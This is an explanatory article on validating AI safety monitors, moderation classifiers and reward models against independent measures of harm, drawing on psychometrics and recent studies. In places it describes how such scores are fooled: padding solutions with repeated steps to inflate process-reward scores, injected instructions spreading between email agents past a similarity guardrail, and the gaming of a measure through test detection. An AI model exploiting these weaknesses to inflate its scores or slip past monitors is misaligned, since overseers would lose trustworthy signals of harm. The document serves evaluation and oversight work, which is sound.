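# Testing whether a reward model or monitoring score tracks the harm it is meant to detect

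## What a proxy score is and what it means for one to be valid

A proxy score is a number that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly, or that is slow or expensive to observe. AI developers use such scores to rate a language model's outputs for dangerous content, to rate its answers for quality, and to detect signs of a harmful request in its internal activity. The developers care about what the outputs do to people or how good the answers really are, and whether a score tracks that outcome is an empirical question.

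OpenAI gives developers a free classifier that screens text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including violence, harassment and instructions for self-harm. A developer can request these scores with each answer a language model generates and withhold any answer that scores above a cut-off. Each score measures the classifier's confidence that the text contains content of that category, not the chance that someone will be hurt. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the classifier can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, though refusing to help build a weapon, for example, hurts nobody. The classifier could also give a low score to working instructions for a weapon if they were written in dry technical prose with no obvious signs of harm.

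OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the classifier's performance by category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A score of 1 would mean that it finds every labelled case without a false alarm. These scores measure agreement with labels, which are themselves only an indirect measure of harm.

In this example, the score is the classifier's number. The harm is the bad outcome the score should detect, such as an injury or a drop in the quality of a system's results. Checking the score requires a reference outcome, which is an independent measurement of the harm. For the weapon answers, this might be a chemist's verdict on whether the instructions would work. Checking also requires measuring both the score and the reference outcome in more than one condition, where a condition is a single setting such as a model, a training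 checkpoint, a level of deliberate corruption or a trial.

Reward models are proxy scores too. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better, then train a model to give each answer a number that fits those preferences. They use the number to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model, called the policy. The harm is usually just that the answers get worse. But a reward model is harder to trust than a moderation score, which people mostly just read, because training changes the policy to increase the reward.

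### Validity belongs to a use

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the distinctions that most later writers start from. In a criterion-oriented study, the investigator gives people the test, independently measures the thing to be predicted (the criterion) in the same people, and correlates the two. The study concerns predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. Both kinds require a criterion that everyone accepts. There is none for "anxiety proneness", and a psychiatrist's rating may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl used the term construct validity for such cases, where the investigator has to support an interpretation of the score with many kinds of indirect evidence.

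Some harms from AI can be defined by a criterion that anyone can check, such as whether a generated program deletes a file. Others, such as whether an answer is "dangerous", are closer to anxiety proneness, a trait that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from other evidence.

A score can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more regular than touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. They also described a kind of evidence that bears directly on AI monitors. When differences between people are hard to assess without the test, an experimenter can cause a change and see whether the test detects it. For example, one maze test showed disruption in patients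 after brain operations when conventional verbal tests did not.

They warned that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Evidence that a score is valid for one use may therefore be no evidence that it is valid for another. A developer who uses the moderation score to sort a queue for human reviewers needs the order to be roughly right. One who uses it to block answers automatically needs a particular cut-off to work. One who compares two releases by their average scores needs those averages to move with the harm each release does, which is different from sorting single answers correctly.

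Philosophers still disagree about whether validity is a feature of the measuring instrument, such as a causal link from the thing measured to the reading, or of how the reading is interpreted or used. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat these views as complementary but work with the second because it provides a procedure: defining the inference to be drawn, stating the conditions under which it would hold, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. Even inferences that are sound individually may not combine into a single argument for using a model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that has a developer's score on questions about supplied texts and its own study of memos that lawyers had reviewed.

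### Three claims that are easy to run together

Somebody who calls a harm score "accurate" may be making any of these claims:

- The score ranks the label. It puts cases in the same order as the labels that its developers trained or tested it on.
- The score ranks the outcome. It puts cases, or whole systems, in the order of the harm they actually do.
- The threshold holds. A cut-off on the score keeps the error rates it had when somebody chose it.

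A score can agree well with a safety label for reasons unrelated to harm. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines a benchmark of photographs in which some scenes make an innocent request dangerous. The unsafe photographs happened to be larger files. A rule that called every image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe, regardless of what the image showed, matched 82.3% of the labels and tied or beat six of the seven commercial models tested. On a corrected set of images without the size difference, the rule did no better than chance.

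Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a public guardrail meant to detect injected instructions spreading from one AI agent to the next. Its score measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the text the agent has read. Against its stored labels, the guardrail reached an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the labels recorded only whether a fixed phrase was present. Xiao instead counted a reply as harmful if it made two later agents carry out the injected procedure, and compared these replies with legitimate ones, many of which quoted or reused text because the user had asked for that. On this test the AUROC was 0.527. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the bad labels. The score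 did carry some information about harm, reaching 0.761 among the attack replies alone, but it was close to useless for telling an attack from permitted copying, which is what a deployer needs.

A score can also track something that often accompanies harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied monitors that read a language model's internal activations. Such a monitor might detect how harmful a request is, or only that the model is about to refuse it. Well-behaved models refuse ordinary harmful requests, so both kinds of monitor agree well with harm labels. A monitor that detects only upcoming refusals isn't much use as a safeguard, because it cannot catch a harmful request the model is willing to answer. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared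 with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate, but the gain followed the model's decision to refuse. The missing check is for what psychologists call discriminant evidence, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) includes in its application of psychometric terms to AI evaluation. It requires that a measure not correlate with things it is not supposed to measure.

A score's threshold can fail even when its ranking of cases stays intact. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, took a simple classifier of a model's activations, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then swapped the underlying model for an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, moved by at most 0.0058 in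 any of them. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged but can push many harmless cases over a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim could fix this easily by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, but resetting the threshold can't fix a score that ranks the wrong thing.

New inputs can make a score's threshold unreliable, as a new model can. Xiao chose a stricter threshold that gave no false alerts on 192 legitimate replies. On replies to new request templates, it gave 15 false alerts in 192 for one language model and 69 in 192 for another, and it now caught 1 of the 19 harmful replies. OpenAI tells developers that they may need to recalibrate policies based on its category scores as it upgrades the classifier.

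The reverse is also possible. A random number between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 0.99 will always flag about 1% of harmless cases, but it can't distinguish them from harmful cases because it flags those at the same rate.

Even when a model ranks risks correctly, it may not warn the user. Barrios and Barrios asked small open models for camera settings to photograph moving trains, using one picture taken from above a rail yard and another taken on the track. One model put the probability that the scene was unsafe at 8.5% for the yard and 26.9% for the track. That order is correct, but both values were below the 50% cut-off, so the model labelled both scenes safe. Without a safety instruction, it gave the camera settings and did not mention the track.

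### The case for proxies and the case against

Proxies are useful in practice because the alternative is often to measure nothing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that monitoring relies on proxies because true labels, human feedback and business results arrive late or never. It recommends keeping the proxies and reviewing a sample of cases, including unflagged ones, once the evidence has come in.

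The best-known argument against proxy scores is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The article proposes that oversight bodies regularly review whether their metrics still correlate with the risks they are meant to track. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about testing pupils. If coaching raises a pupil's test score but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellect.

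In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, resources are limited and the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value. True value depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, lowering it a little would free resources to improve a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy further, so it could not yet have been at its maximum.

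Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with true value x + y and a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Somebody who can measure only happiness and maximises it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both features started at 3, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises slightly from 4.

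So the theorem alone does not show that proxies do damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach that conclusion by adding a technical condition, which Neth rejects partly because it rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth uses a simpler assumption: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and the world would be worse than it is now if that feature were at its minimum, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than not starting. This assumption seems modest for most things people care about. However, the result concerns only the long run and does not show when true value starts to fall. Near the starting point, a proxy may be what Neth calls "locally valid", meaning that raising it also raises true value.

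The argument applies to maximising a score, so it gives good reason to distrust a score that drives training, but not one that someone only reads. In training, the risk is overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true outcome stalls or falls. Neth considers two remedies, stopping when true value starts to fall and switching to a new proxy, and finds both limited because they require knowing which way true value is moving. That is difficult to know, which is why a proxy was wanted in the first place. The obvious solution is to measure the real outcome occasionally, even though this is difficult, and a tracking test is a disciplined way of using those measurements.

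### The test in five steps

1. Fix the orientation. Before looking at any results, write down which direction of the score should mean more harm. A moderation score should rise with harm. A reward should fall, so its sign has to be flipped, and after that a positive correlation always means that the score tracks the harm. Some signals have no natural direction. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes monitoring signals based on matrix rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of data varies, that can go up as well as down when a language model suffers damage. Its monitor therefore watches both directions, and the damaged models have no part in choosing the direction or the threshold. An evaluator who picks the sign afterwards can turn a failure into a success.

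2. Measure the harm independently. The reference outcome should not rest on the same features as the score, or the test will suffer from criterion contamination, as a guardrail does when its labels reward the same surface wording that its score reads. Xiao's measure, what two later agents actually did, took no account of the guardrail's score.

3. Vary the harm. Without variation there is nothing to track. One of the two language models in Xiao's experiment passed on no working instruction in 72 attempts, so nobody could calculate what share of harmful replies the guardrail would have caught there. The evaluator has to find conditions that differ in harm or create them, as the psychologists did when they induced a change and looked for it in the test.

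4. Correlate. Across conditions the usual figure is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how far two measurements put the same cases in the same order. For single cases that are either harmful or harmless, it is the AUROC.

5. Inspect the shape of the response by plotting the score against the harm. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) did this for signals of the quality of rubrics, the lists of criteria by which graders mark an AI's work. It damaged rubrics for 15 tasks at three levels, with about 27%, 53% and 77% corruption on average. Some signals fell steadily as the damage grew, and their slope gives an estimate of its severity. A redundancy score stayed flat across the whole range, and at least one signal moved the wrong way.

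## Choosing an independent measure of the harm

A reference outcome is independent of a score when their errors are unrelated. Both should respond to the harm, but the reference should be no more likely to be wrong where the score is wrong than anywhere else. If both underrate the harm in politely worded answers, they will agree, and the evaluator will mistake their agreement for evidence that the score works.

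*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on language-model evaluation and safety, warns that if a reference measure reuses the score's test items, judge, reward model or selection rule, the two can agree because both are wrong on the same cases. It suggests measuring behaviour under a separate set of attacks, having someone else judge the harm, or choosing in advance an outcome that covers both robustness and usefulness.

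### Five candidates and the errors they share

| Reference outcome | What it costs | Error it may share with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour: what happens when a person or program acts on the output | A safe test environment for each kind of harm | Little, if the check ignores what the score reads, but it covers only the behaviour that the evaluator thought to test |
| Expert judgement | Many hours of specialists' time | Experts may react to the same alarming wording, or see only cases that a score picked out |
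| AI judge | Little per case, plus the work of validating it | Blind spots from similar training, and a taste for length or formatting |
| Gold reward model: a second reward model treated as the truth | Training or obtaining that model | Biases in preference data or a base model that both have in common |
| Real-world incidents | Long waits and few cases | People find incidents where they look, and the score may tell them where to look |

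Human labels can repeat a score's errors when that score is used to choose which cases people label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from models under attack, and reports average accuracy only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that a fifth automated judge had already flagged, because checking the rest would have used up the budget, so their labels cannot show how much harm that judge missed. The selection also removed most plain refusals, which judges and people rarely disagree about, so the near-chance accuracy applies to hard cases and not to the full range of answers a judge would score in use.

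AI judges are cheap enough to use in panels, and a unanimous panel looks like strong evidence. How strong depends on whether the judges err on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express a panel of n judges as an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ. The ten open-weight judges had a ρ of about 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a ρ of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

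The formula measures how much independent information the votes carry, but a panel with more independent information isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone.

Other panels gave similar results. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge. Correlated errors matter most when the score under test also comes from a language model or a reward model.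 Ulurmak and Kurban list known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers, particular formatting and text from related models. A reward model may well share some of these preferences.

Incidents are the closest thing to the harm itself, but somebody has to notice and record them. Police figures for crime, for example, partly reflect which groups the police watch. If a company investigates only the conversations its monitor flags, its incident log will contain no harm that the monitor missed. A monitor can also change the outcome. If staff successfully intervene whenever the score is high, the cases with the highest scores may do little harm, making the score look useless.

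### Criterion contamination

Psychologists have written since the 1940s about studies in which the criterion draws on the same information as the test. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured the effect of this overlap. They gave 110 people two interviews, one that went through the symptoms of depression and one about their life history. They used the number of symptoms in the first interview as the reference, and had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, estimate that number from a transcript. Its estimates correlated with the reference at 0.90 when it read the symptom interview and at 0.57 when it read the life history interview.

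The two sets of estimates correlated about equally well with a separate depression questionnaire that the participants had also filled in (0.53 and 0.55). The higher figure had come from reading the same answers that produced the reference. Li and colleagues regard this as a test of reliability, because the model acts as a second rater of the same interview.

Criterion contamination occurs when the label used to validate a harm score shares features with the score and differs from the harm itself. Xiao defines it formally using a surface feature that the score rises with, such as the overlap between two texts. The label is contaminated if it correlates positively with that feature and disagrees with the harm in some cases. A label that meets both conditions may or may not make the score look better than it is.

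Xiao proves that a score with an AUROC of 1 against a contaminated label can have any AUROC from 0 to 1 against the harm itself. The proof holds the score and the label fixed and changes only which cases are harmful.

1. Give every case two random numbers, S and U, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the other. The score is S. It carries no information about U.
2. Label a case harmful if S is above 1/2. Every case with that label outscores every case without it, so the AUROC against the label is 1.
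3. Choose a number a, at least 0 and less than 1. Let the true harm match the label when U is at most a, and be the opposite of the label otherwise. The label is then right for a share a of the cases, whatever their score, and half of all cases are harmful.
4. Among the harmful cases, a share a now has scores in the upper half and a share 1 − a has scores in the lower half. Among the harmless cases these shares are reversed.
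5. Draw one harmful and one harmless case at random. With probability a², the harmful one is in the upper half and the harmless one in the lower, so the harmful one scores higher. With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half, and the harmful one scores higher half the time. In the remaining draws it scores lower.
6. The AUROC against the harm is therefore a² + a(1 − a), which equals a.

If a is 0.5, the score ranks the harm no better than chance. If a is 0, it ranks every harmful case below every harmless one, although its AUROC against the label is still perfect. The same construction doesn't work when a is 1, because the label and the harm would be identical and there would be no contamination. For that value, Xiao instead calls a case harmful when S is above 3/4. The label is then wrong for a quarter of the cases, but the score still ranks the harm perfectly. Contamination therefore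 makes the high AUROC uninformative about whether the score tracks the harm, but doesn't prove that the score fails.

Validity does transfer if the truly harmful cases and the cases labelled harmful have similar score distributions, and the same holds for the harmless cases. Let ε₊ be the total variation distance between the two distributions for harmful cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of scores. Let ε₋ be the same distance for the harmless cases. The AUROC against the harm then differs from the AUROC against the label by at most ε₊ + ε₋, because an AUROC is an average, over random pairs, of a number between 0 and 1, and moving a share ε of one distribution changes that average by at most ε.

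If the distances are 0.05 and 0.03, for example, an AUROC of 0.95 against the label guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.87 against the harm. In the proof above, both distances are 1 − a, so the bound allows a gap of 2(1 − a), twice the actual gap. But estimating these distances requires knowing the true harm for at least a sample of cases, and an evaluator with such a sample can usually estimate the AUROC against the harm directly.

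### What the guardrail missed

Xiao's experiment with the text-similarity guardrail measured harm by whether email agents obeyed a planted instruction. The instruction was to do a harmless sum with a number in the agent's current message and to pass the instruction on. Each agent received a new number, so copying an earlier answer did not count as obeying.

One of the two language models produced 19 harmful replies in 72 attempts. The guardrail, at its default threshold, missed 8 of them and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Of those 70 false alerts, 68 were on tasks where the user had asked the agent to quote a text or reuse a template. It flagged all 30 replies that fully did the requested copying. Blocking every flagged reply would have reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 122 to 90.

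With a higher threshold, the recalibrated guardrail caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies and still gave false alerts on new request templates. In an earlier run, where the legitimate replies used for calibration and testing came from the same templates, the stricter threshold gave no false alerts but caught none of 13 harmful replies. No threshold could separate harmful from legitimate replies well, because the score ranked permitted copying near the top.

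None of the harmful replies contained the fixed phrase behind the guardrail's original labels, so a check for that phrase would have missed all of them. But the experiment was small, and the 95% interval for the share of harmful replies caught at the default threshold runs from 35% to 77%. The experiment also placed each reply directly in the next agent's input and tested only whether agents would carry out one harmless task. It therefore doesn't measure how often such instructions would spread in a real email system, or whether agents would obey more damaging ones.

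### A health score that tracked cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The hospital they examined automatically flagged patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment in its care programme. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the score to predict medical costs, which insurance claims record well.

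The score looked fair when compared with cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The researchers then plotted a different outcome, the number of active chronic conditions, against the score, with a separate line for each group. The lines would have coincided if a given score had meant the same level of illness for everyone, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed similar gaps.

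This happened because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers link this difference to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Sick people cost more on average, so a single correlation between score and illness across all patients might have looked strong. The problem was visible in the plot because it used an outcome other than the training label and displayed each group separately. Someone testing a moderation score could split the cases by language or topic in the same way.

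The researchers also had to check that the care programme wasn't distorting the comparison. The score decided who got help, so if the programme had greatly changed patients' health in the same year, health would have been a poor test of the prediction. They found no sign of a large effect. The developer later worked with them on a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

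### Severity and chains of proxies

Few AI safety tests can be checked against an independent record of harm, in the way a medical score can be checked against patients' diagnoses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Developers turn an idea of safety into a set of prompts, and about 68% of the benchmarks use only isolated, single-turn exchanges. The developers then collect a model's answers and reduce them to a number, typically treating the judgments of an automated labeller or an AI judge as the truth. An evaluator who validates a monitoring score against such a benchmark is comparing one proxy with another.

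Most of these benchmarks also do not measure how bad an outcome is. In 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as indicative, but the pattern is clear. A pass-or-fail reference counts an insult and a working recipe for a weapon equally, so it cannot show whether a score rises with severity.

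One recommendation is to use a grounded scale, like those used to grade injuries in trauma medicine and software vulnerabilities in computer security. Where no such scale exists, a ranking of harm levels that experts can defend is still useful, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the levels.

The measure should also account for how often each kind of request occurs. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each kind that was not refused by how often that kind appeared in a collection of real conversations. This gave about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries, a much larger relative difference than between the unrefused shares alone.

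### Checking the reference itself

Experts may not agree on what counts as harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. Their agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an evaluator would most want a reliable reference.

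In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different clinical priorities as reasons for their ratings: avoiding risk, keeping the person engaged, or attending to the person's culture. The average of their ratings may therefore match none of their standards. An evaluator can compare the score with each expert's ratings separately to see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of expert.

Ulurmak and Kurban point out that noise in the reference can make a good score look bad, so they want evaluators to repeat the reference measurement and report its uncertainty. Under classical test theory, if the errors are random, even a perfect score cannot correlate with the reference more strongly than the square root of the reference's reliability. For one rater with a reliability of 0.3, that limit is about 0.55. Averaging three such raters raises it to 0.75. But averaging reduces only random error,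 and much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was systematic.

Panels of AI judges can make the reference look more precise than it is. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result (z = 2.03), but counting each pair once did not (z = 1.52). The same thing happened in up to 28% of the panels they drew. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors.

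A human-labelled set may contain many cases without a clear answer. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 model answers and settled their disagreements, but 108 answers were still labelled ambiguous or partly compliant. A yes-or-no scheme would have required them to label each of those 108 as a yes or a no. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated judges had disagreed, so typical agreement may be higher.

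Labels can also be consistent and still describe something other than the harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. However, it counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the model's instructions would fail in practice. That definition suits a study of obedience to harmful requests, but it would be a poor reference for a score meant to predict injuries.

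The documentation may describe the labels incorrectly. According to the code behind the guardrail that Xiao tested, a positive label meant that a reply contained the fixed phrase. This held exactly in several of the stored data files, but in one file only 86 of 1,579 positive cases contained the phrase. Searching the stored replies for it was enough to reveal the mismatch. Xiao also recalculated the published error rates, which the code had estimated by interpolation. For one version of the classifier, the code reported a false alarm rate of 50%, but a direct count gave 1.5%.

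## Building test conditions in which the harm varies

An evaluator with a sound reference outcome still needs test cases in which that outcome varies. If ten models all do equally little harm, the score will show no correlation with harm, whether it is excellent or useless. If the models differ only slightly, random error in the score and the reference can hide the differences and make a decent score look poor.

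Researchers can vary the harm by training copies of one model on harmful examples or by damaging good answers. This gives stronger evidence than comparing existing cases, such as models already on sale, but it usually takes more work.

### Changing the harm on purpose

Suppose older chat models do more harm than newer ones and also write clumsier prose. A score that detects only clumsy prose would rank these models correctly by harm, but it would fail on a fluent model trained to give dangerous advice.

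Eronen (2024) explains in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* that if two quantities correlate only because a third drives both, the correlation breaks down once the first varies for some other reason. Eronen uses an interventionist definition of causation, under which X causes Y if some intervention that affects Y only through X would change Y. An evaluator can approximate such an intervention by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with dangerous answers and one with safe answers of similar length and style. Fluency and topic then can't easily explain a difference in score.

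Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) use the same idea to define validity in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. On this view, a correlation may be evidence of validity but doesn't make a test valid.

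The requirement that the attribute exist matters for AI because a word like "harmfulness" can cover several things. Eronen gives the psychiatric example of "impaired concentration", which may mean a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. These are different phenomena that may each affect questionnaire answers differently. Varying one named harm, such as insecure code, is therefore safer than varying "unsafety" in general.

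The main objection to the causal definition is that it doesn't specify how much of the variation in the score the attribute must cause. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers both extremes. If every change in the attribute must change the score, and nothing else may, then hardly any test in the human sciences is valid, since motivation and mood affect scores on even a good intelligence test. If any effect is enough, then almost anything the attribute affects is a valid test of it. Intelligence may slightly affect income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure, so a travel survey would be a valid intelligence test.

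An intermediate threshold would suit some purposes but not others. Larroulet Philippi's example is the 17-question Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which may be good enough to show which of two regions has more depression. But some of the questions are about sleep, so a sleeping pill could improve the score without relieving depression, and researchers in a drug trial might then mistake the pill for an antidepressant.

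Borsboom and colleagues separate validity from overall quality, so they could answer that the travel survey is valid but poor. Larroulet Philippi sees little use in a label that applies to such a poor instrument, because researchers call a test valid to approve its use. This objection seems right for AI monitors. An evaluator can show that the harm affects the score by deliberately varying the harm, but also has to find out how large the effect is and what else affects the score, and then judge both against the intended use.

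### Answers, models, checkpoints and doses

The harm can vary between single answers, models, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), or versions that contain known amounts of a deliberate fault. Past randomised trials can also serve as conditions.

| What varies | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Sorting or blocking individual outputs | Whether average scores put whole models in the right order |
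| Models | Comparing releases or suppliers | Whether age, size or style explains the result |
| Training checkpoints | Watching a training run | Whether the score follows the harm or just the amount of training |
| Graded doses of a fault | The claim that this fault moves the score | Whether other faults, or naturally occurring ones, do too |

A monitor's score can rise with harm among each model's answers but fall with harm across model averages. For example, model A might give harmful answers 10% of the time and model B 40% of the time. The monitor gives A's harmless answers a score of 0.5 and its harmful ones 0.6. B's style is plainer, and its answers score 0.2 and 0.3. Each model's harmful answers score higher than its harmless ones, but A's average is 0.51 and B's is 0.24, so the monitor ranks the more harmful model as safer. A monitor that gave every answer from A 0.5 and every answer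 from B 0.6 would rank the models correctly but be useless for deciding which of a model's answers to block.

Psychologists have had a similar debate about whether findings about groups apply to individuals. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people may describe a causal relation that holds across the group but not for any single person. To draw conclusions about one person, researchers must also model what happens within that person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) responds to a critic, Weinberger, who claims that an attribute inferred from test results can be a cause only if it acts within each person. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute but does have to test a score at the level where people will use it.

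### The two-sided test

A score that rises with the harm may also rise with features unrelated to it. A two-sided test checks that the score changes when the harm changes and stays the same when only the wording or format does. Both checks are necessary because a score that changes with every edit might pass the first, and a score that never changes would pass the second.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a version of this test on language models that judge AI agents. Such a judge reads a safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, then labels the record safe or unsafe. They kept the record fixed and changed the policy, so they varied the standard for harm rather than the harm itself. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. They also reworded policies in ways that should leave verdicts the same, by restructuring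 sentences, replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewording preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, exceptions and threshold.

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the least stable of the four small judges. It changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but repeating the same prompt changed 6.8%, and the excess of 1.1% was not statistically significant. For the other three judges, the excess was between 3.5% and 7.6%. The largest figure for any one kind of rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentence structure changed.

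Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Of the 398 changes, 397 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The smallest effect of the policy switch was about three times the largest excess effect of a rewrite, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". Still, wording alone changes enough verdicts to affect close comparisons.

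A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, passed both halves. Rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than reruns did, and the lenient policy changed 59% of its verdicts, all in the right direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent policies, but that share may reflect ordinary noise, since there was no excess over reruns. The ranking of the small judges by excess also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess under the first policy and the largest under a second one, so a developer should run the test with the policy it uses.

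*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Here the harm is a wrong answer. The researchers had a language model write five solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems and insert errors into half of them. They kept 4,687 solutions and measured how well each reward model's score correlated with correctness. Then they made three edits meant to leave correctness unchanged: adding steps that repeat earlier ones, reordering steps where the logic allowed it, and inserting words such as "clearly".

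The loss of correlation was recorded separately from the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%. An edit that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, but one that shuffles the scores can destroy it without raising the average.

Simple arithmetic shows when padding pays. Suppose that a reward model averages its step scores, that a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and that somebody inserts m repeated steps with an average score of q. The overall score then changes by

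m(q − r) / (k + m)

If a solution's eight steps average 0.6, adding four repeated steps that average 0.9 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.7, although the solution is no better. Reordering may instead act like random noise. If that noise is unrelated to both correctness and the original score, and varies as much as the original score does, the score's correlation with correctness falls to about 71% of its former value.

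The models had different weaknesses. Repeating steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering affected Math-Shepherd most, lowering its correlation with correctness by 0.152 from a starting value of 0.381. Inserting confident words lowered no model's correlation by more than 0.020. Adding neutral filler as a control lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, so the larger drops were not a general effect of unfamiliar text.

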